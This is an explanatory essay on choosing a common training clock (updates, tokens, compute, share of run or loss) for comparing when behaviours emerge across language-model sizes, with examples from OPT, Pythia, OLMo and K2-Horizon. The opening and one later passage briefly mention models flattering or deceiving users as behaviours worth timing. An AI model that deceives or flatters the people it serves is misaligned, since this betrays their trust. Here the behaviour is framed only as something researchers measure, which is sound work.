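# Choosing a common clock for comparing language-model training across model sizes

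## What a training clock is and why one is needed

Large language models are programs that predict text, and they acquire their abilities gradually over weeks or months of training. They may also acquire behaviours that affect safety, such as flattering users, refusing dangerous requests or deceiving. Researchers can find out roughly when a behaviour appears by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one. So far they have done this mostly with small open models. The models that cause the most concern are far larger and come from companies that don't publish such copies.

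To apply a finding from a small training run to a large one, a researcher has to decide which points in the two runs correspond. This requires a training clock, the quantity used as the time axis when comparing runs. Hours and days work poorly because they depend on how many chips the developer had. The usual candidates are the number of updates, the number of tokens, the computation spent, the fraction of the planned run completed, and the loss.

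### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a very large arithmetic function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually did. After doing this for a batch of tokens, the program calculates the direction in which a small change to each parameter would have made the correct tokens more probable, and shifts all the parameters slightly that way. Each shift is called an update, or step, and a run is a long series of updates. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia suite of models for studies of this kind. Each Pythia model went through 143,000 updates on batches of 2.1 million tokens, about 300 billion tokens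 in all (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*).

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one point in a training run. A behaviour's trajectory is the series of measurements of it across a run's checkpoints. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume after a crash. The K2 Team (2026), whose report *K2-Horizon* covers six open models from an Abu Dhabi institute, saved a checkpoint about every 250 updates, then deleted most of them to save space, usually keeping one every 5,000.

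The pretraining loss measures progress in this first and longest stage, pretraining. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text held out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

### The candidate clocks

**Updates** are the easiest thing to count, and checkpoint names usually include the count. But the amount of text processed per update can vary widely. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studies OPT, a model family from Meta. The 125-million-parameter model took 600,000 updates of half a million tokens each, and the 13-billion-parameter model took 75,000 updates of 4 million. Both finished at 300 billion tokens, but after 10,000 updates the small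 model had processed 5 billion tokens and the large one 40 billion. Counters can also restart. The largest K2-Horizon model trained in two phases, each numbered from one, so "update 100,000" refers to two different points in its training.

**Tokens seen**, written D, is the number of updates times the batch size. It measures exposure to text, but it counts repeats (only 180 billion of OPT's 300 billion tokens were unique), and a token is not a fixed amount of text. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the larger models have about 250,000, so the same document breaks into more tokens for the smallest model.

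**Training compute**, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with N parameters,

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The model uses two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more to trace the error back through the network. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so N in the formula then has to mean the active parameters. The formula is approximate even for dense models. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in *Gemstones* that it was inaccurate for unusually wide or narrow networks, and they wrote their own function to count operations.

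**Share of the planned run** is the number of tokens seen so far divided by the number the developer planned to use, so it goes from 0 to 1. It matters because developers often fit the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to the planned length. Calculating it requires knowing that length.

**Loss** measures how well the model now predicts, while the other four clocks measure what has gone into it. Comparing models at equal loss, or matched loss, ignores how each model got there. The evaluator has to measure every model's loss on the same held-out text and in the same unit. Training logs alone can mislead. The training loss of the largest K2-Horizon model averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 updates of its first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 updates of its second, after the team had changed the data mixture and reset the optimiser. A researcher who used those figures as clock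 readings would wrongly conclude that the model had returned to an earlier point in its training.

### The loss law

Parameters, tokens and loss obey a fairly regular relationship. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since even a perfect model cannot predict every word a writer will choose. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens, and it shrinks as training goes on. Researchers fit the five constants E, A, α, B and β to measured losses within one model family.

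Now fix some target loss L* and ask how many tokens a model of size N needs to reach it. Rearranging gives

D = [B / (L* − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β).

A larger N makes A/N^α smaller, which makes the denominator larger and D smaller, so a larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens. The saving has a limit, because even an infinitely large model would need [B / (L* − E)]^(1/β) tokens. A small model can't get its loss below E + A/N^α, however much text it trains on, so some points on a large model's loss clock have no counterpart in the small run.

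A larger model can reach a target loss with fewer tokens than a smaller one and still use more compute. If it is ten times larger and needs half the tokens, it uses five times as many operations. It therefore reaches the target earlier when progress is measured by tokens, later when measured by compute, and at the same point when measured by matched loss.

Choshen and colleagues applied the law partway through training, using losses from 485 pretrained models. They treated a half-trained checkpoint as a finished model trained on half the text, which is not strictly accurate. Fits that used intermediate checkpoints still predicted final losses substantially better than fits that used only finished models, once the researchers discarded roughly the first 10% of each run. The best typical error was about 4%, close to the variation of up to 3.5% between runs that differ only in their random starting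 point. All five of the law's constants varied a good deal between model families, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Excluding the start of each run is also awkward, because simple abilities tend to form there. Tigges and colleagues found that some of the internal components they followed in Pythia emerged at 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of the run.

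### Which runs have public checkpoints

Much of the early evidence came from OPT and Pythia. Xia and colleagues got OPT's intermediate checkpoints from its developers. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models, namely OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and the 7-billion-parameter Amber and Crystal from the open-model project LLM360. It uses about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that OLMo 3 has a training dataset of six trillion tokens and that all its checkpoints are open.

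LLM360 has since moved to much bigger runs. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) presents a model built for reasoning, which has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 12 trillion tokens, according to Interconnects' *Latest open artifacts*. K2-Horizon followed in September 2026.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion | 18 to 36 for each model studied; every 4,000 updates early on, up to 20,000 later | Xia and colleagues |
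| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model; updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 | Tigges and colleagues |
| Gemstones | 50 million to 2 billion | 350 billion | over 4,000 in total; every 2 billion tokens | McLeish and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | at least 1 trillion | about 20 per model used, over the first trillion tokens | Liu and colleagues |
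| Amber, Crystal | 7 billion each | at least 1 trillion | about 20 per model used, over the first trillion tokens | Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | about 6 trillion | all open | The Decoder |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | several, from various stages | Interconnects |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion | 36 to 70 per model, over all stages | *K2-Horizon* |

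Checkpoint labels also differ between model families. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's output layer develops, used 32 checkpoints each from several Pythia models and from OLMo 2 7B. The OLMo 2 checkpoint names give both the update number and the token count, but Pythia's give only the update number, so the user needs the batch size to work out the token count.

Other recent releases either have checkpoints too far apart to time changes during training or are unfinished. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and checkpoints from each major training stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with "major intermediate checkpoints". OpenEuroLLM is publishing checkpoints of the 9-billion-parameter model Prelude, which is still training towards 10 trillion tokens.

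The spacing between checkpoints limits what anyone can learn from a model family. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has 70 public checkpoints. Even if all 70 fell within its 22 trillion tokens of pretraining, they would be more than 300 billion tokens apart on average, which is longer than an entire Pythia run. Pythia is therefore still better for studying a behaviour that forms in the first ten billion tokens.

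The design of a model family also determines which clocks can be distinguished by comparing its models. All Pythia models share the same batch size and total number of training tokens, so equal updates, equal tokens and equal share of the run coincide, and no comparison within Pythia can show which of the three matters. The same is true of four K2-Horizon models (3.7B, 7B, 32B and the mixture-of-experts 36B). These have the added advantage that the 3.7B and 36B models processed identical batches at every update, as did the 7B and 32B models. Comparisons within OPT can distinguish updates from tokens, but not tokens from share of the run.

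### How far away the frontier is

How far these families are from a frontier run (the training of one of the most capable models of its day) depends on the clock. Measured in tokens, the gap is small. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, not much more than the 22 trillion used for the mid-sized K2-Horizon models.

The largest training runs use far more compute than the Pythia, OPT or K2 models. The 6ND rule gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the largest Pythia model, 3 × 10^23 for the largest OPT model, 4 × 10^24 for the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model and 5 × 10^24 for K2-V2. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times K2-V2 and more than 20,000 times the largest Pythia. The gap may already be larger, since a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a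 guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language-model compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold gap is nearly three years of growth.

Outsiders often cannot place a frontier run on these axes, because most of the clocks require N, D and the planned training length. OpenAI and Anthropic neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

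### The practical question

A researcher who sees a behaviour appear while training a model with about a billion parameters may want to predict when it will appear in a model hundreds of times larger. K2-Horizon has a suitable pair, the 0.9B model and the 375B model. The larger model has about 430 times as many parameters outside its token tables, but only 27 times as many active ones. The behaviour might, for example, first appear in the small model after 500 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its run.

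If tokens are the right clock, the large model should show the event at 500 billion tokens too, 3% of the way through its pretraining. If the right clock is the fraction of the run completed, the event should come at 1.5 trillion tokens. Matching the number of updates gives 2 trillion, because the large model's batches are four times the size. Matching compute, counting active parameters, gives 19 billion tokens, or about 560 updates, when the large model's learning rate was still warming up. Matching loss would put the event somewhere before 500 billion tokens if one loss law covered both models, but they differ in vocabulary, data and architecture, so someone would first have to measure both losses on the same text and in the same unit. These estimates span a factor of about a hundred, and the small model's trajectory alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

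## First step: state the claim, and see whether it depends on the clock

The estimates for the 375B model differ a hundredfold because the question was when a behaviour will appear in a larger model. Some other questions about the same two runs have one answer on every clock. So before choosing a clock, a researcher should write down exactly what they want to claim. People often run four kinds of claim together:

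- An order claim: behaviour A arises before behaviour B within a run.
- A same-time claim: behaviour A arises at the same time in small and large models.
- A lead claim: at equal time, the larger model is further along.
- A gap claim: the interval between A and B is long or short, or longer in one model than in another.

The sentence "larger models learn to refuse dangerous requests earlier, and soon after they learn to recognise them" makes three claims. The order claim is that these models learn to recognise dangerous requests before they learn to refuse them. The lead claim is that larger models learn to refuse earlier than smaller ones, and the gap claim is that refusal comes soon after recognition. Changing the clock can alter the lead and the gap, but not the order.

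### One pair of runs on three clocks

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo 2 models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. A model can answer by picking the country that its training text mentions more often, by favouring whichever country comes first (or last) in the question, or by comparing the areas. At 26 checkpoints per model, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from the countries' frequencies, positions and true areas. They dropped each factor in turn to see which the predictions relied on most.

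The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models relied first on frequency, then on position, and finally on the correct comparison. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models reached the stage of relying on position but never learned to compare. The table shows when each change occurred in the two larger models, with compute calculated using the 6ND rule.

| | Tokens | Updates | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of strategies, both models | frequency, position, comparison | the same | the same |
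| Correct comparison arises, 13B | 999 billion | 119,000 | 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Correct comparison arises, 32B | 403 billion | 48,000 | 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gap since the first public checkpoint, 13B | 990 billion | 118,000 | 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gap since the first public checkpoint, 32B | 394 billion | 47,000 | 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

The larger model learns to compare much earlier than the smaller one if training is measured in tokens or updates, but at practically the same time if it is measured in compute. Both models show the frequency heuristic at their first public checkpoint. The gap between that heuristic and the correct comparison is two and a half times as long in the smaller model when measured in tokens or updates, and about equal in the two models when measured in compute.

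The tie in compute depends on how the event is defined. If the event is instead the first checkpoint that gets more than 70% of comparisons right, the 13B model reaches it at 504 billion tokens and the 32B model still reaches it at 403 billion. The larger model then needs about twice the compute. The next step covers how to set such thresholds.

### Why order survives a change of clock

Suppose a function h converts each reading s on a run's old clock to a reading h(s) on a new one, and h is strictly increasing, meaning that s < s′ implies h(s) < h(s′). If A arises at s_A and B at s_B, with s_A < s_B, then h(s_A) < h(s_B), so A also comes before B on the new clock.

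Updates, tokens, compute and share of the planned run all increase with every update, even if the batch size changes. The emergence order within a run is therefore the same on all four clocks, and a researcher who only wants to claim an order doesn't have to choose between them.

Comparisons between runs can depend on the clock, because each run converts tokens to compute at its own rate. If a 1-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter model both acquire a behaviour at 50 billion tokens, the larger one has used ten times the compute. A claim that two models of different sizes acquire a behaviour at the same time therefore can't hold in both tokens and compute.

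Suppose the larger model has k times as many parameters as the smaller model, and the smaller model needs r times as many tokens to acquire the behaviour. The larger model leads in tokens if r is greater than 1, but in compute only if r is greater than k. For the two OLMo 2 models, k is 32/13, or 2.46, and r is 999/403, or 2.48. These are nearly equal, so the models tie in compute.

The condition is often hard to meet. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten runs per size with different random starting points. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string of numbers, larger models learned the ability after fewer updates on average. All Pythia models use the same batch size, so the larger models also needed fewer tokens. But the largest model has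 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would lead at equal compute only if it needed less than a twenty-ninth of the tokens.

In the same experiment, runs of the same size acquired the same ability at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never acquired it. With only one run per size, as in OLMo 2, part of a lead may therefore be due to chance.

Within a single run, claims about the relative size of gaps hold under some changes of clock but not others. Converting tokens to compute multiplies every reading by a constant, so if the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C in tokens, it is also twice as large in compute. Converting to loss changes the ratio, because loss falls steeply at the start of training and slowly later, so ten billion tokens cover much more of the loss axis early on than near the end. A logarithmic axis also changes the ratio. If three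 behaviours arise at 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens, the gaps are 9 and 90 billion tokens, but they look equal on a logarithmic plot.

### When some clock lines up every event

Statisticians who study human growth have a similar problem. Girls reach puberty at different ages, so averaging their growth curves age by age blurs the growth spurt. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, distinguish clock time, here a girl's actual age, from system time, a scale on which all girls reach puberty at the same point. Each girl has her own strictly increasing "time-warping function" that converts one to the other.

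A researcher could try the same with training runs, giving each run its own strictly increasing conversion so that each behaviour emerges at the same point in every run. For behaviours that all the runs reach, this is possible if and only if those behaviours emerge in the same order in every run.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose such conversions exist. Each behaviour then has one common time, which is the same for all runs. By the earlier proof, converting a run's clock doesn't change the order of its behaviours, so the behaviours in every run must follow the order of their common times.

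To see that it is sufficient, suppose every run reaches the behaviours in the order E1, E2, …, Em, and give them the common times 1, 2, …, m. For one run, let t1, t2, …, tm be the times at which it reaches them. Plot the points (t1, 1), (t2, 2), …, (tm, m) and join them with straight lines, extending the line upwards to the right and downwards to the left. Both coordinates increase from each point to the next, so the line is a strictly increasing conversion that sends each behaviour to its common time. Doing this for every run lines up all the runs. Behaviours that tie in one run have to tie in all of them. Marron and colleagues call this construction landmark registration.

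If two runs reach even one pair of behaviours in opposite orders, no clock can line up every behaviour across them, so there is no point in looking for one that does.

The positive half of the result is much weaker than it may seem, because the construction uses the event times and so fits by design and predicts nothing. Marron and colleagues point out that landmarks are only discrete evidence about a continuous function and leave out what happens between them. For a behaviour that nobody has yet timed in the large run, the fitted conversion would at best show which two known events it falls between. An unfinished frontier run may have no event times to fit.

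A researcher can measure tokens, compute and loss without knowing when any behaviour arose, so if one of them lines up the events across model sizes, that is a real finding. But all three can fail to do so even when the models acquire the behaviours in the same order. Suppose a small model acquires A at 10 billion tokens and B at 20 billion, and a model ten times larger acquires A at 5 billion and B at 15 billion. Neither event matches in tokens. Neither matches in compute, because reaching A and B in the larger model takes as much compute as training the small model on 50 and 150 billion tokens. Loss would line up both events only if the two models happened to have equal losses at A and again at B.

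A quick test is to divide each behaviour's event time in one run, measured in tokens, by its event time in the other. With a constant batch size, updates, tokens, compute and share of the run are proportional to one another within each run. So if any of these clocks lines up the two runs, the ratio of their token counts must be the same for every behaviour. In the example, the ratio is 2 for A and 1.33 for B, which rules out all four clocks. When the ratio is constant, its size shows which clock fits. It is 1 for tokens and the inverse of the ratio of parameter counts for compute.

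Changing the clock only moves events along the time axis. The two smaller OLMo 2 models never acquired the comparison skill, so they lack it on any clock. It also isn't always clear whether a model with a lower score is late or weaker. Marron and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in Montreal's weather, where a cold April may mean that spring came late or that the whole year was cold.

### Where the order itself can go wrong

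The proof about order requires a strictly increasing conversion, and loss doesn't always provide one. In the small Llama-style model of *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026), the validation loss was 3.69 after 1 million tokens, 2.80 after 4 million and 3.90 after 20 million. A loss of 3.69 therefore corresponds to two different points in training. Sorting the checkpoints from highest loss to lowest would put the one at 20 million tokens before the one at 1 million, and would reverse the order of any behaviours that arose at those two checkpoints.

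Large runs have such reversals too. The training loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped at the start of its second phase and never returned to its earlier level, finishing the phase at 0.98. Sorting by the logged loss would place 8 trillion tokens of later training before the end of the first phase. Measuring loss on the same held-out text throughout would remove the effect of the changed data but not the short spikes, of which the 7B model's run had 403. One remedy is to use the lowest held-out loss reached so far, which can never rise, though it produces ties where the measured loss went back up.

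Update counts can also mislead because developers often return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes badly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes such restarts after the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model diverged. The K2 Team rolled back the 7B model 43 times, once by 22,124 updates, or about 440 billion tokens. After a rollback, two checkpoints with the same update number can belong to different attempts. The proof applies to the sequence of updates that led to the final model, so a researcher working from raw logs has to leave out the abandoned attempts.

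Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show which of two abilities arose first. Baherwani and colleagues date an ability to the midpoint between the first Pythia checkpoint that has it and the checkpoint before. Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 updates apart, so two abilities that arise up to 2 billion tokens apart can get the same date.

The problem is worst at the start of training. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they form after somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, but the first OLMo checkpoint comes at 4 billion. Anything else already present in that checkpoint seems to have emerged at the same time. Chan and colleagues avoided this by retraining the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch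 for 1,000 updates. The frequency heuristic was already dominant at update 200 in seven of nine tasks. Liu and colleagues, who compare emergence orders between models, chose checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, assuming this would separate the skills they tested.

Finally, a researcher may pool checkpoints from several models into one series, which can reverse the order of events. Suppose A comes before B in every model, but one study measures only A, in a small model, and finds it at a trillion tokens, while another measures only B, in a large model, and finds it at 400 billion. The pooled series would put B first.

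Sorting models by perplexity can have a similar effect. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models trained on different collections of text could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. This ability improved as perplexity fell within one training run, but it did not follow perplexity reliably between models. The model with the lowest perplexity was the best at it, but the models with the second and third lowest didn't have it at all. If the models were pooled and sorted by perplexity, the ability would seem to vanish and return.

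### Four plots of the same OPT models

Xia and colleagues plotted one set of test results against four clocks. They used checkpoints from six OPT models with 125M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B and 175B parameters. All six use the same tokeniser and training data, so their perplexities are comparable.

The tests were 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The tasks include working out dates, identifying figures of speech and answering simple ethical questions. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a new question, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer. They plotted the average accuracy across tasks for each checkpoint.

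| Clock | Which model has the higher average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tokens | the larger |
| Updates | the larger |
| Compute | the smaller, except for the 125-million-parameter model |
| Validation perplexity | neither; the curves largely overlap |

All four plots show the same accuracies at different horizontal positions. The claim "larger models are ahead" is true in two plots and mostly false in one. In the other, the models are roughly tied.

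The plot against updates is the hardest to interpret because the batch sizes differ. Zhang and colleagues varied them mostly for computational efficiency, and the batches don't grow steadily with model size. After 10,000 updates, the 30-billion-parameter model had seen 40 billion tokens and the 175-billion-parameter model only 20 billion. A model's lead at equal updates therefore reflects both its size and the amount of text it has seen.

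The plot against compute can't compare every pair of models. By the 6ND rule, the 1.3-billion-parameter model used about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP in its full run. The earliest checkpoint Xia and colleagues had for the 175-billion-parameter model comes after 8 billion tokens, when the model had already used 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the two never share a point on the compute axis. The advantage of smaller models at equal compute is therefore a result about models of fairly similar size, and it doesn't show how a 1-billion-parameter model would compare with one a hundred times larger.

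The loss law may explain why the smallest model is an exception. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) plots the law's predictions against compute, and the loss of smaller models drops faster at first but levels off at a higher value. A small model therefore leads for a while and then falls behind. The 125-million-parameter OPT model, trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter, was probably past that point for much of its run. So even with compute as the clock, which model leads can depend on the amount of compute at which they are compared.

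### Where equal perplexity was not enough

Besides average accuracy, Xia and colleagues tracked the models' predictions of individual tokens at about 100,000 positions in a set of books. They sorted the tokens by whether the model had already learned them, was still learning them, or was getting worse at them. The trajectories of different models again mostly overlapped when plotted against validation perplexity. The exception was a group of tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept getting worse at, while larger models got worse and then recovered.

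The researchers then looked for text on which small models would do better than large ones. They tried replacing some or all of the words with random tokens, and they tried wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but larger models still gave both kinds of text higher probability. So the researchers generated their own text. For each possible next token, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability from the 125-million-parameter model's. They discarded the negative results, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and chose the next token from those.

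The resulting text was grammatical but strange. One passage begins "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". Perplexity on such text rose with model size, even for the intermediate models that were not used to generate it and for GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on different data.

Matching perplexity fails on this text because two models with the same validation perplexity can give it quite different probabilities. During training, the smallest model kept getting better at predicting it. The 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse, and the larger models mostly got worse. The researchers interpret this to mean that every model goes through a stage of favouring such text, and that the smallest never leaves it. If so, no clock can line up the turning point across all the models, because the smallest never reaches it.

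The researchers made this text specifically to separate small models from large ones, so it doesn't show that such failures are common. It does show that models with equal average loss can behave differently. This matters for alignment-relevant behaviours because they may affect only a small part of what a model writes.

Xia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. They limit this conclusion to models trained on the same data, with the same objective and similar procedures. They expect the link between perplexity and task performance to be less clear when the data or architectures differ, and later studies of matched loss test this. They used only multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, which are close to what models do in pretraining, and left tasks that require writing an answer to future work.

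They also warn that averages may hide patterns in individual tasks. Two models could have the same average accuracy but be good at different things, so overlapping average curves are weak evidence for an order claim. In plots of 18 individual tasks, accuracy still broadly followed perplexity but fluctuated a lot from one checkpoint to the next. On six of these tasks, ability seems to appear suddenly at a certain model size when only finished models are compared, but accuracy rose gradually during training.

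## Second step: mark when each behaviour arises and compare the orders

To check a claim about the order in which behaviours arise, a researcher has to record when each one appears in each training run, then compare the orders across runs. This doesn't require a shared clock, as the previous step showed.

### From scores to a rank correlation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a test for each behaviour and a threshold, such as 50% of answers correct.
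2. In each run, find the first checkpoint whose score passes the threshold. This gives the behaviour's emergence time.
3. Rank the behaviours in each run from earliest to latest.
4. Correlate the ranks of the two runs.

The usual measure for the last step is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of behaviours and d is the difference between a behaviour's ranks in the two runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

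Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. Billa dated a task to the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. Here are five of the tasks, at the middle level, in two of the models:

| Task | Updates, 405,000 parameters | Rank | Updates, 7.4 million parameters | Rank | d² |
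|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of six bits | 900 | 1 | 3,700 | 2 | 1 |
| Sorting five numbers | 1,100 | 2 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3 | 3,900 | 3 | 0 |
| Remainders after division | 6,500 | 4 | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Multiplying a one-digit by a two-digit number | 6,900 | 5 | 4,700 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when it rests on only five events. Five events have 120 possible orders, and eight of those would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one about once in fifteen tries. A convincing comparison needs dozens of events.

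### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison to test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, the idea that skills emerge in a stable order across models and that combined skills emerge after their components. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". Another 38 tasks are composites, most of which chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or translating "hola" and spelling the answer backwards. An answer counts only if it matches the correct string exactly.

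The ten models were three from OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo 3 7B, Amber, Crystal and four from Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlations across the 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying came early in all the models, as did working out simple pronouns. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, then word endings, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

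The correlations seem to depend on size at least as much as on model family. OLMo 2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which trained on different data, than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72). The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B, which differ 32-fold in size. The pattern isn't strict, since Amber correlates equally well with OLMo 2 1B and 7B. But if agreement weakens as the gap in size grows, the mean of 0.81 among these models overstates how closely their orders would match that of a frontier run.

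The evidence on composites is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it came before one component, and in 3 before both. Those 3 all involve finding the first letter. The separate test of that skill uses whole sentences, while the composites use single words, so the component test may simply be harder.

Probability alone could produce much of the expected order. If a model gets each of two components right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the composite right only 72% of the time. The composite will therefore pass an 80% threshold later than either component, even if combining them requires no extra learning. Composites that involve spelling backwards mostly scored zero throughout training. A composite that never emerges can't come before its components, so any such cases among the 54 don't support the hypothesis.

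Liu and colleagues also predicted the trajectories of composites without testing the intermediate checkpoints on them. They averaged a model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly, which gave one vector per task, and assumed that tasks with similar vectors have similar trajectories. The squared correlation between predicted and actual trajectories averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The method uses the trajectories of other tasks in the same run, so it can't estimate when a behaviour arises in a run without public checkpoints.

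### How the threshold changes the answer

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other definitions of emergence, using nine of the models (36 pairs).

| A task emerges when the model first reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| half of its own best score on the task | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
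| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

The orders agree well under a fixed threshold but much less under a relative one. For Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, the correlation is 0.72 when the threshold is fixed at 50%. It falls to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no relation, when the threshold is half of each model's own best.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. Many of the tests have only 20 questions. A small model that never gets more than two right reaches half of its own best score with one right answer, perhaps by luck and perhaps very early in training. A large model that eventually gets all 20 right has to reach ten. Passing the threshold is a quite different achievement for each model, so there is little reason to expect the ranks to match.

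A fixed threshold is therefore better for measuring when models become able to do something. A relative threshold marks when a model has made most of the progress it will ever make, and these models differ on that measure. The data show that models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters pass a fixed level of accuracy in broadly similar orders, which is not enough to conclude that the order of emergence is independent of scale.

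For some alignment-relevant behaviours, neither 50% nor 80% is a natural threshold. For example, a model that deceives its users in 5% of conversations already has a serious problem. The researcher should choose the threshold before looking at the trajectories, then repeat the ranking with a higher and a lower one.

### Behaviours that never arise

Liu and colleagues tie all unreached tasks for last place, as if they had emerged at 1,001 billion tokens. This can greatly raise the correlation. Suppose two models learn five of ten tasks in opposite orders, and neither learns the other five. The correlation over the five learned tasks is −1. If the five unreached tasks share last place, each with the average rank of 8, the correlation over all ten is 0.72.

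A relative threshold leaves that bin almost empty, because any model that gets some answers right eventually reaches half of its best score. Some of the drop from 0.86 to 0.53 may therefore come from losing the tasks that both models fail, as well as from noise in weak models' scores.

Leaving out the unreached tasks also has drawbacks. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reused Liu and colleagues' tasks for four models with 254 million parameters and kept only the 17 on which at least one model reached 80%. This removes the shared bin, but it limits any conclusion to tasks easy enough for a model of that size, and it can leave in tasks that some of the four models never learned.

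Putting all unlearned tasks in a single last bin combines tasks a model might learn with more training and tasks it might never learn. Billa's hardest multiplication task, for example, has a blank for both the smallest and the largest model. The smallest completed its 100,000 updates without learning the task. The largest stopped at 18,000 updates because of limited compute, while the four models in between needed 43,000 to 56,000 to learn it.

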